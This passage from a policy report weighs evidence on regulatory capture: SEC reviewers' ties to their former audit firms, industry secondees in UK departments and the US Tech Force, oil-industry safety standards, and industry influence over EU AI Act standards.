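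The German bank study largely avoids this problem. Behn and colleagues examined large loans at all 45 banks that used the new system, rather than selecting banks that had failed or been accused of cheating. They found that the same banks made roughly accurate estimates when no capital requirement depended on them. This is good evidence that the incentive mattered and that regular supervision did not remove its effect. But default estimates involve a lot of judgement, and companies may have less room to distort a figure that anyone can verify, such as the number of aircraft delivered.

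To find out how often company data mislead, overseers would have to check a random sample of submissions and publish every result, including those that matched the company's data. They would also have to compare figures that affect a company's costs with figures that don't, as the German study did. The FAA's arrangement with Boeing could allow a small comparison of inspectors. If similar aircraft come up for certification each week, the agency could compare the defects found by its own inspectors with those found by Boeing's employees. Boeing might schedule the aircraft with the fewest defects for its own weeks, so the FAA would have to control the order. Even then, the comparison would cover only faults in finished aircraft. To learn how often companies withhold design tests, investigators would need to search the internal records of randomly chosen projects, including ones where nothing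 had gone wrong.

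## Whether staff hired or borrowed from industry go easier on it

An overseer with complete and accurate data still needs people to read it critically. Many of these people used to work in the industry, and some are on loan from it. They may be more lenient than other officials, or their experience may help them find problems that an outsider would miss. The most direct evidence comes from accounting, where errors often surface later and researchers can check who missed them.

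### Errors that SEC reviewers missed

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets. Publicly traded companies need an outside accounting firm to audit their accounts, and the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) do most of this work. SEC staff then review the published accounts, write to the company about anything that looks doubtful, read its replies and decide whether to press further. If the accounts contain a serious error, the company corrects them in a restatement.

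Most of the SEC's accountants came from the Big Four, so a reviewer who used to work for Deloitte will sometimes examine a company that Deloitte audits. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva tested whether reviewers miss more errors when the company's auditor is their former employer. They called these reviewers "connected". They got the work histories of more than 250 SEC accountants through freedom of information requests and studied over 19,000 reviews.

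A reviewer may report few errors because they are lenient or because the accounts are sound. To separate these explanations, Kubic and colleagues studied accounts known to contain an error because the company later restated them. Teams with a connected reviewer were about 30% less likely to catch the error.

That figure comes from an early version of the study. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, the McCombs School of Business' summary of the version published in *The Accounting Review*, reports that teams without a connected reviewer caught 32% of the errors, while teams with one caught 16% to 19%, depending on team size. That is 41% to 50% fewer, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

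Connected reviewers were less likely to ask about the part of the accounts that later proved wrong, and when they did ask about it, their comments were less likely to lead to a restatement. They also made fewer comments on accounting in general and challenged companies' replies less.

Shared training could explain the missing questions. An accountant who learned at Deloitte to record a type of sale in a certain way may see nothing odd when a Deloitte client does the same. Shared training less obviously explains the weaker follow-up, since by then the reviewer has noticed something. Toynbee suspects that reviewers do this unconsciously. One of the researchers stresses in McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that the effect appears even when the reviewer has no financial stake in the company or its auditor. This looks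 more like cultural capture than self-interest, although some reviewers may hope to return to their old firm.

The SEC did not assign reviewers at random, so connected teams may have received accounts with errors that were harder to spot. But the gap narrowed as reviewers spent longer at the SEC, and it was smaller for those who had held another job between leaving the accounting firm and joining the SEC. A fading attachment to the old firm would explain both patterns better than harder accounts would.

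### Why a one-year restriction misses most of the effect

The SEC seems to keep new reviewers away from clients of their former audit firms, though the researchers could not find an official policy. Reviewers had a 3% chance of being assigned to such a company in their first year and a 25% chance in their second. Four firms audit most public companies, so 25% is roughly what random assignment would produce.

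The effect is strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years, so a one-year restriction covers between a fifth and a third of that period. Many cooling-off rules would not cover these assignments at all, because they apply only to work on the former employer itself, and here the reviewer examines a company that the former employer audits.

Suppose the SEC reviews 100 companies with errors in their accounts, and each company has a single reviewer who joined from the Big Four and is now in their second year at the agency. About 25 of the companies would get a connected reviewer. By a rough calculation from the published rates, the SEC would catch about 4 of those 25 errors, instead of the 8 it would catch if those reviewers had no connection. It would catch about 28 errors in total, compared with 32 if nobody had a connection. The other 68 would be missed either way, so old loyalties cause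 some of the missed errors but far from most of them.

The SEC might not lose much expertise under a longer restriction. A former Deloitte accountant barred from reviewing Deloitte's clients for five years could still review other firms' clients. Kubic thinks a period longer than one year could improve the reviews, and notes that the American Accounting Association bars people from reviewing work from their former institution for five years. Toynbee cautions that a fixed cutoff might be hard for the SEC to implement with so few staff.

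### Whether industry experience helps

About 76% of reviewers had a link to a Big Four firm, so many "unconnected" teams must have included a former Big Four accountant reviewing another firm's client. The study's results therefore mainly describe what happens when accountants examine work their old firm approved, and they do not show that the SEC should hire fewer people from accounting firms. Toynbee herself considers practical knowledge a key advantage of hiring from industry, because it helps reviewers focus on the riskiest areas.

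Some evidence suggests that professional knowledge helps. *Styles of Regulators*, by Do and Zhang, examined the SEC's letters to companies and found that reviewers who were certified public accountants were associated with fewer later restatements. These reviewers' questions may have led companies to improve their accounts. But a company also avoids a restatement if nobody finds its error, so fewer restatements do not prove better oversight. And certification does not show where a reviewer has worked.

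A study of 192 high-ranking people at the EU's banking, securities and insurance authorities in 2018 casts doubt on how much technical knowledge senior recruits bring. About 85% had moved between the public and private sectors at least once, and about 40% at least twice. According to King's College London's *Why 'revolving door' in top financial sector jobs may not be quite* (2021), those who had moved several times tended to work in law, government affairs or policy, not in trading or investment management.

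The researchers think this makes the revolving door less worrying, because these people understand regulation from both sides, but they did not measure how strict anyone was. Their findings also weaken one of the main arguments for hiring from industry. A bank's former head of government affairs may know how the rules affect the bank without being able to tell whether its risk model is sound.

Research on people who leave government for industry is also mixed. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) described the research as inconclusive on whether such moves had weakened the SEC. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang suggest that senior regulators who want a private-sector job may regulate more actively to show employers their competence. A company might want to hire the official who gave it the most trouble. The prospect of an industry job may therefore make officials stricter, while past loyalties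 may make them more lenient. The SEC review study measures only the effect of past loyalties.

### From former employees to secondees

Unlike the SEC's reviewers, who had left their accounting firms, a secondee still has a job at the firm and may be on its payroll. No study comparable to the SEC one seems to exist for secondees' decisions, so any estimate of their leniency has to extrapolate from former employees.

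There are good reasons to expect at least as strong an effect among secondees. The SEC reviewers' bias was strongest in the first few years after they left the firm, and most secondments end well within that time. A secondee whose next promotion depends on the firm also has more reason to please it than the former employees had. The SEC reviewers who had worked somewhere else between the firm and the SEC did better, and secondees have no such gap.

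Other differences may make a secondee's bias easier to guard against. Everyone in the office knows who employs a secondee, so managers can assign work accordingly and colleagues can discount the advice. An SEC reviewer's connection to a company's auditor is much easier to overlook. Many secondees also advise or do technical work, while someone else makes the decision. These protections depend on how the office uses the secondee. A busy office that borrowed an expert because nobody else understood the subject may have trouble discounting the expert's advice.

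Secondment also creates a risk that the SEC study could not have measured, because it arises after secondees return to industry knowing how officials think, what they are planning and where the rules are weak. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 on a similar problem at the US Treasury, where tax lawyers from the Big Four accounting firms helped draft rules that benefited their former clients, then returned to their old firms with promotions and higher pay.

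In Britain, the big accounting firms openly lent staff to the Treasury. It took staff on loan 209 times from the start of 2007 to August 2011, mostly from these firms, according to figures cited in *Levelling the playing field*, Havenhand and Hawley's study of business influence for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. In 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the Big Four for helping the government write tax law and then advising clients how to use it to pay less tax. One of its examples was KPMG, which had lent staff to work on a lower tax rate for profits from patents and later marketed its advice on the scheme.

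Someone who helped design a tax relief can also help companies claim it correctly, so an adviser's later work on the same law does not prove that the adviser weakened it. The committee's concern still holds even if the drafting was honest, because clients value knowledge of a law's weak points, and an adviser who expects to sell that knowledge has less reason to remove those weak points.

The clearest case of misuse involved an outside adviser rather than a secondee. A partner at PwC Australia signed confidentiality agreements to advise the Australian Treasury on laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. He passed confidential plans to colleagues, and PwC used them to win business from the kind of company the laws targeted. Australia's regulator of tax advisers cancelled his registration, and the case became public in January 2023.

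Permanent staff can also take a regulator's secrets with them when they leave. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the work of audit firms. Former board staff who had moved to KPMG told the firm about the board's inspection plans, according to George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024). The same article reports research suggesting that former regulators may improve the audits of firms that hire them, partly by identifying risky clients. An audit firm can therefore gain from hiring a former regulator even if that person reveals no secrets, which makes an outright ban harder to justify.

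### Regulators that borrow staff

The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pension schemes in the UK, has borrowed staff from major consultancies. When the trade magazine *Professional Pensions* asked its readers about this, a third worried about conflicts of interest, but most thought the benefits outweighed the risks. One reader argued in the magazine's *Buzz* that consultants had nothing to gain by manipulating the regulator for clients, though they might gain by manipulating the tax authority. Another pointed out that borrowing a consultant costs much less than hiring the firm.

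These readers work in the industry that lends the staff, so their approval is weak evidence. One critic among them worried that consultants would shape regulation to benefit consultants, which is a different concern from leniency. Another complained that the regulator was ordering pension trustees to commission expensive reviews from accounting firms. A secondee could serve their employer by making rules stricter, if companies or trustees then had to buy more of the employer's services. A study that looked only for missed violations would not detect this.

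The UK Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for public companies, relies more heavily on secondees. Its staff include people on loan from law firms, accountancy firms and investment banks, and its director general has often been a banker on secondment. The panel has to rule quickly while a bid is under way, so recent experience of takeovers is especially useful.

The panel also has a protection that many regulators lack. In a hostile bid, the bidder and the target have opposing interests and their own expert advisers, so if a secondee favours one side, the other will notice and can challenge the ruling. If an SEC reviewer fails to question a company's accounts, investors cannot challenge the omission because they do not know about it. Even if borrowed staff serve the panel well, the arrangement may not work for a regulator that deals with companies one at a time, or with an industry whose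 members all want the same lenient rule.

### Secondments into UK departments

UK government departments do not routinely publish who is on loan to them. Havenhand and Hawley studied six departments with economic responsibilities and found none that did, so they had to use freedom of information requests. The Cabinet Office refused to provide anything because it did not hold the information centrally, but the others supplied enough for a partial count up to October 2024.

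| Department | Period begins | From industry | From universities | From charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | January 2020 | 16 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Business and Trade | February 2023 | 19 | 7 | 1 |
| Energy Security and Net Zero | February 2023 | 38 | 16 | 1 |
| Science, Innovation and Technology | February 2023 | 10 | 29 | 6 |

The technology department (DSIT) took most of its secondees from universities. But counting secondees by type of employer can miss other interests, such as those of the employer's funders. In March 2026, openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that DSIT had taken staff from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consulting firm. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, is a major funder of the institute.

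Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), joined the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on secondment in November 2024 and stayed for 11 months. TBI paid for the secondment. On LinkedIn, he said he advised on how to deliver the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and provided "strategic steer" on its priorities. TBI told openDemocracy that the secondment was public knowledge because he had announced it at the time.

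Another case concerned Laura Gilbert, who had led the government's team of AI specialists. According to openDemocracy, TBI hired her and then sent her back to her old job for four months, which might have avoided rules on former officials lobbying their old colleagues. Gilbert said she was on secondment from the Ellison Institute of Technology, not TBI, and had returned to help hand over her team. OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* lists her as working for the Ellison Institute, with one day a week at TBI and one at DSIT. A former official returning to hand over a team is quite different from a company placing its own lobbyist, but outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened if the department publishes nothing.

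Faculty, a British AI company, also lent DSIT a mid-level employee for four months from October 2024. The government would not say what this person worked on. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. Both came from other departments, and openDemocracy reported no evidence that the secondment helped it win them. A government spokesperson made "no apologies" for bringing in experts from universities and industry, and said the usual ethics rules applied to all secondees.

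Those rules are demanding on paper. Cabinet Office guidance from October 2024 says that secondees should not have roles in which they:

- communicate with government in ways that could influence a decision or policy touching the department's interests;
- work on bids involving their home organisation or its competitors;
- see sensitive commercial information about those competitors.

Taken literally, the first of these rules would prohibit much of what a policy secondee does. Westgarth started at DSIT the month after the guidance came out and, by his own account, advised on the government's main AI policy. Either the department read the rule more narrowly or it accepted the risk.

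DSIT has continued to bring in outside experts, advertising 12-month part-time secondments into its policy teams from autumn 2026. The government is also breaking up the department. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*, a report on the minister for AI, cites the Institute for Government's warning that abolishing DSIT could lead to a loss of expertise. If permanent specialists leave during the reorganisation, their successors may need borrowed staff even more.

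### Stock and recusal in the US Tech Force

The US government has started borrowing managers from companies on terms that leave them with a direct financial interest in those companies. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to hire about 1,000 engineers and other specialists, mostly early in their careers, for one or two years. Experienced managers would come mainly from partner companies. The number of partners grew from about 30 to 37 by June 2026, and they included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*.

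The managers take unpaid leave and receive a government salary. Technology companies also pay staff in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest, or become the employee's, in instalments as they stay at the company. Someone who resigns usually loses any unvested shares. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) feared few people would accept such a loss, but a criminal law forbids federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work.

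*Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), issued in March by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the managers could generally keep their shares. The office considered an employee who received a stock award in December 2024, vesting quarterly over three years, and began a year in government in January 2026. The company had granted the stock before any discussion of the Tech Force, and the only condition was continued employment, so the office treated the shares as pay for earlier work at the company, with no intentional, direct link to the government job.

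Suppose the award was worth $240,000, an invented figure. If the share price stayed the same, each quarterly instalment would be worth $20,000. The employee would receive $80,000 in shares before joining the government and $80,000 during the year there. The last $80,000 would depend on returning to the company. If the share price doubled while the employee was in government, the shares still to come would double in value. The ruling covers whether this counts as outside pay for government work, but the employee would still have a reason to care how government decisions affected the company.

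A separate law deals with that interest by requiring officials to withdraw from matters that could affect their finances. OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that Tech Force members would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their company. It also said the managers would work on specific technology projects and not hold policymaking positions. The lawyers relied on both points when they judged that the employee would have little power to influence the agency on the company's behalf.

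Their reasoning is not limited to technology companies, but it would give less support to a regulator that wanted to borrow someone on the same terms, because an employee who helped decide whether a product was safe could affect the company far more than one who updated an agency's payroll software. The lawyers also limited their conclusion to standard stock awards at large public companies and did not consider executives' more complicated pay or stock in start-ups.

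Critics doubt that recusal will work in practice. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, pointed out in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* that Tech Force members could advise on AI while holding stock in an AI company. They could easily recuse themselves from work on a contract with that company. It is much less clear whether someone with Nvidia stock should help decide how much AI an agency uses, because Nvidia's sales depend on overall demand for AI.

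OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argued that the benefits of outside experience could justify a limited risk, and said that OPM would not put a former private-sector employee in a position to make purchasing decisions (Rogelberg 2026, *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*). That restriction removes the most obvious conflict, but a manager who writes the technical requirements for a new system can still favour a supplier without choosing the winning bid.

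The number of borrowed managers appears to be small so far, though OPM had spoken of recruiting more than 100. In May 2026 the programme's director said the first was about to start and 15 or more were in the pipeline, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. The first had started at OPM by June, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. Kupor said in November that about 500 engineers were at work, half the original goal, but FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* gives no separate figure for managers on leave.

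The Tech Force is not a regulator, and neither are most of the other bodies that borrow policy staff. The kind of influence a lenient or loyal employee could have depends on what the host body does.

| Body | Whom it hires or borrows | Does it regulate the industry? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Former Big Four accountants | Yes, it reviews companies' accounts |
| The Pensions Regulator | Secondees from consultancies | Yes, it oversees pension schemes |
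| UK Takeover Panel | Secondees from banks, law firms and accountancy firms | Yes, it rules on takeover bids |
| UK Treasury | Secondees, many from finance and accounting | No, it makes economic and tax policy |
| DSIT | Secondees from universities, companies and think tanks | Mostly no, it makes technology policy |
| US Tech Force | Engineers, and managers on leave from partner companies | No, it modernises government systems |

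That could change if the Tech Force starts testing and monitoring AI models, which LawAI's *US Tech Force* suggests it could do, partly because such work would attract talented recruits. A manager on leave from an AI company could then end up testing that company's models or a competitor's, and the assumptions behind the stock ruling would need to be reviewed.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

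Who pays a secondee affects both the person's loyalties and which organisations can afford to lend staff. The employer usually keeps paying the salary and invoices the host, according to Tech Monitor, but TBI paid for Westgarth's 11 months at DSIT. Free staff appeal to a department with a tight budget, and companies can spare them more easily than charities can. Havenhand and Hawley think charities lend so few people partly because their resources are limited. If departments paid, they could borrow from a wider range of organisations, but this would not guarantee independence. The SEC's reviewers were government employees and still caught fewer errors at their old firms' clients.

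The same study is good evidence for a broader form of recusal. A reviewer who withdrew only from matters involving the former employer would still examine companies audited by that employer, which is where the researchers found the effect. A useful rule would therefore have to cover the former employer's clients, and perhaps its main competitors, since an official can help a company by being hard on its rivals. A broader rule leaves fewer matters that a specialist can work on. The SEC can manage this because it can divide the four large audit firms among hundreds of accountants, but a small regulator with one expert on a subject could not.

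The SEC results support a cooling-off period of three to five years for staff who join from industry, at least for work connected to their old firm. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British government on ethics, surveyed 63 regulatory bodies and found that fewer than a third had a policy on staff leaving for the industry they regulated, and even fewer had one on hiring from it. The committee thought a ban on such moves would be neither achievable nor desirable, and recommended that regulators at least follow the civil service's rules.

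A cooling-off period is poorly suited to secondment, because secondees are meant to return to their employer. The host could instead bar them from advising clients on any law or policy they had worked on, for a year or two after they return. That would have addressed the Public Accounts Committee's complaint about the Big Four. It would do less to stop someone willing to pass on secrets, as the PwC partner did despite his confidentiality agreements, because that person could tell colleagues the bar didn't cover.

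Publication is cheap by comparison. In 2013 the Committee on Standards in Public Life recommended that UK departments publish their number of secondments each year, but more than a decade later Havenhand and Hawley still had to ask for the figures. A useful register would also list the lending organisation, who was paying and what the secondee worked on. There is no direct evidence that publishing these details makes secondees more impartial, but without them nobody can find out whether it does. Kubic and colleagues could measure the problem at the SEC only because they obtained its accountants' work histories and could match them to individual reviews.

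Departments also need to check that people follow the rules, because a secondee's promise of recusal means little if nobody looks at which meetings they attended. In a 2024 report, the UK's National Audit Office found that 71% of the public bodies it surveyed had no management information on whether civil servants were complying with conflict-of-interest rules. Only one of the 35 bodies could show it had checked that its safeguards were in place.

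An overseer could also limit the share of a team that comes from the industry, or from any one company. This should help if other members catch what a colleague misses, but the SEC results suggest that they often do not. Teams with a connected reviewer had a much lower catch rate, even though the other members could have asked the missing questions. They may have deferred to the person who seemed to know the auditor best. A stronger version would give the final decision to someone without a connection, or have a second team review a random sample of the same accounts without seeing the first team's comments. The second review would let the SEC measure how many errors the connected reviewers missed without waiting years for restatements.

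## Whether standards drafted by industry come out weaker

An official with no ties to a company may still have to apply a standard that the company's engineers helped to write. Companies usually supply many members of the private committees that draft technical standards, so they have a chance to choose details that suit them. It is hard to tell how often this weakens a standard, because there is rarely a version written by someone else to compare it with.

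### How a private standard gains legal force

In the United States, a federal agency can make a private standard legally binding by naming the standard and its edition in a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. A 1995 law requires agencies to use standards from private bodies where practical instead of writing their own. If the body that wrote a standard later publishes a stricter edition, the old one remains the legal requirement until the agency amends its regulation.

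The European Union's "harmonised standards" are voluntary, but if a company follows one, the authorities must presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" puts the burden of proof on the authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU's 2024 AI Act relies on these standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Companies will assess most of these systems themselves, so a vague standard would leave them judging their own work by vague criteria.

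A harmonised standard for the AI Act normally goes through these steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
2. Experts draft the standard in working groups. They join through a national body, which may charge a membership fee, and they typically pay their own travel costs.
3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, in a stage called the enquiry.
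4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity takes effect.
6. A member state or the European Parliament can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

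Four organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment can take part in the drafting but cannot vote. The EU gives them grants for their work on all standards, including those for AI. On average, the consumer body ANEC receives €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000.

The European Commission can refuse to publish a standard's reference, but it can't rewrite the standard. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the AI standards committee. They explained the law and looked for problems but did not draft the standards. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found faults in their structure, scope and level of detail. Such early warnings matter because a refusal at the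 end would leave companies without a standard shortly before the law applied to them.

### The oil industry's lobby and standard-setter

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the main trade association for the US oil and gas industry, lobbies the government on offshore drilling and runs the committees that write many of the technical standards for it. By 2010, federal offshore rules incorporated dozens of API's standards. In April that year, BP's Macondo well blew out, killing 11 people and sinking the Deepwater Horizon rig.

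A national commission appointed by President Obama to investigate the Deepwater Horizon blowout reported in January 2011 that the American Petroleum Institute's (API) lobbying compromised its ability to set reliable safety standards. API had regularly opposed rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer, because the rules would also make it more expensive. An industry representative told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected what almost any operator could already manage rather than the industry's best practice. The government relied on those standards when it wrote its own rules, which had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or for the pressure test that the rig's crew misread before the blowout.

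A committee can produce a weak standard even if no member intends to. Suppose five operators work at safety levels of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 out of 10, and each opposes any standard above its own level. A majority could agree on a 6, but a standard that needs everyone's consent can't go above 4. Real committees usually need only broad agreement, so they may set a higher standard than that, but the least careful operators still have more influence than they would in a majority vote.

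API objected on its website that the commission had judged a whole industry by one accident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). A single blowout cannot show how API's standards compared with those a public body would have written. The regulator could also have filled the gaps itself. The campaign group Oil Change International pointed out that the regulator had its own conflict of interest, because it was supposed to both oversee drilling and maximise the government's revenue from it. The industry representative's complaint is better evidence because it came from inside the industry, although a company with strict practices could gain if its competitors had to match them.

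The commission recommended an independent safety agency and a review of standards at least every five years, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. It also wanted the industry to create a safety institute like the one for nuclear power. Scientific American's *Safety First* explains that the nuclear institute inspects every plant, and that some of its inspectors work at other plants and can spot what the owner has overlooked.

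After the spill, the government separated safety oversight from revenue collection, but API continued to draft standards. Regulators tightened the rules partly by making more of API's documents compulsory, including safety management guidance that operators had been free to ignore. Testimony published by the House Natural Resources Committee describes industry task forces that worked with regulators on better drilling standards. API also set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but kept it within its own organisation.

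### Who writes Europe's AI standards

CEN and CENELEC created a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The committee does not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned it. The group added others whom colleagues had named in posts or who appeared in online material such as conference profiles. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the group reported finding 143 people.

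| Type of member | Number found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group counted companies and consultancies together to reach its headline figure of 55%. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials accepted that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. By February 2026 the Commission was citing a different figure, from a questionnaire JTC 21 had sent its members in March 2025. In those results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

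Both counts could be roughly right. Some consultants may have described themselves as independents, and without the consultancies, companies make up only 38% of the LinkedIn sample. The sample is also incomplete, since the committee had more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, the industry share including consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. A consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to mention the committee online, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who does. The questionnaire may also be biased, depending on who chose to answer it. Its results are on a platform that requires a login.

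The Commission could not settle the matter from its own records, because the platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no documents showing this. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions at a meeting, and that this looked like consensus before the expert realised they all had the same line manager.

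The number of members may be a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, while a small company usually joins one. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although delegation leaders must present their national committee's agreed position.

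Other interests also hold important positions. The small business organisation chairs the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. Several civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the drafting groups. They have less influence over the final vote, because companies are strongly represented in the national bodies. In Britain, which still takes part in European standards work, two of the 89 members of the national AI committee came from civil society.

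Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude the companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason not to ban company employees, but it does not explain why their employers' names should be secret. The Commission also argued that minutes and working papers are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

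### Late standards and a later law

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025. The deadline was optimistic because standards often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). JTC 21 also had to cover questions of fundamental rights, which harmonised standards had not addressed before. It missed the deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

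CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 with emergency measures, set out in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the final vote, and any comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard.

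These measures could easily favour large companies, which can best afford to keep experts active in the committee. They also make the enquiry less useful to an outsider, who might point out a real flaw and still see the standard published unchanged. Leaders of several of the standards projects asked to restore the usual consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN and CENELEC answered such concerns by saying that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

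The delay eventually changed the law. The Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk AI start only once standards and other support were ready, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. A slow committee could therefore have postponed the rules, though only until a latest possible date included in the proposal. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in 2026, set fixed dates instead. Rules for most high-risk uses will now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028, a year later than planned.

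By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act was in place, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary its researchers updated that month. That standard, EN 18286, covers AI providers' quality management systems. The standards on risk management, accuracy, data and bias were among those still in development.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suggested that large technology companies might be causing delays on purpose because they preferred to settle standards at the international level. There is no direct evidence of this, and delay also hurts companies that need to know what they must do. But a company that wants weak rules gains something from a late standard, even a strict one.

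If a standards committee is slow or produces a poor standard, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows the standard. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime, it might publish guidance to fill the gaps. The power to replace a bad standard should encourage JTC 21 to write a good one, but only if companies believe the Commission's AI Office has enough specialists to write the replacement.

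### Two versions of an AI management standard

The dispute over the quality management standard allows a rare comparison of texts. An international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, and a Microsoft employee had edited it. People who have worked in both the international committee and JTC 21 said that industry is even more dominant in the international committee. One of them said that large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

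The Commission judged the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable, mainly because it defines risk as risk to the organisation that uses it, while the AI Act defines risk as possible harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Suppose a company's hiring software unfairly rejects 40 disabled applicants a year. The company expects to pay €50,000 in legal claims, and fixing the software would cost €200,000. If risk means risk to the company, it could reasonably decide to do nothing, but if risk means harm to people, it has to consider the harm to all 40 applicants, however few of them sue.

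The two texts also differ in how much they require. International standards often contain recommendations, which a company can ignore, but only requirements can support the presumption of conformity under EU law. An expert who worked on both committees blamed lobbying by technology companies for the lack of requirements in the international standards.

JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted the AI Act and changing the rest. The argument delayed work on the European standard by more than a year. ANEC contributed throughout, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission published the reference to EN 18286 in October 2026.

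This is fairly good evidence that a standard from a more industry-dominated committee would have protected people less, but weaker evidence that companies deliberately made the standard less protective. ISO/IEC 42001 was written for organisations around the world before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and many management standards define risk from the organisation's point of view. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, explained that the international standard concerns an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act concerns products.

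The case also suggests that safeguards can work. The companies that wanted the international standard did not get it, because the Commission had the power to refuse and said early on that it would. It is less clear that this would work for the remaining standards. With the quality management standard, officials could compare two definitions of risk and see that one did not fit the law. To judge a standard on bias, they would have to decide how much bias is acceptable in different kinds of software and whether the tests can detect it. The AI Act gives them little guidance on this, since it only requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable".

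Hallensleben acknowledged that standards tend to focus more on a company's process than the result, which makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the standards work, warned that a company could complete every required step for finding bias and still sell a biased system. Public drafters might have the same problem, because they would be working from the same law.

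Evidence from outside AI is mixed. The aircraft battery standard that Boeing and its suppliers helped to write had the same weakness as their own test, but the private experts in Thaw's health data case wrote strong rules. According to Shrishak, companies in the AI committee try to bring a standard as close as possible to their internal policies. The standard's strength would then depend on whose policy prevails.

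### A code written by independent experts

The EU used a different method for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The AI Act called for a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply. The AI Office appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, to lead the drafting. The Commission received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 people and organisations asked to take part.

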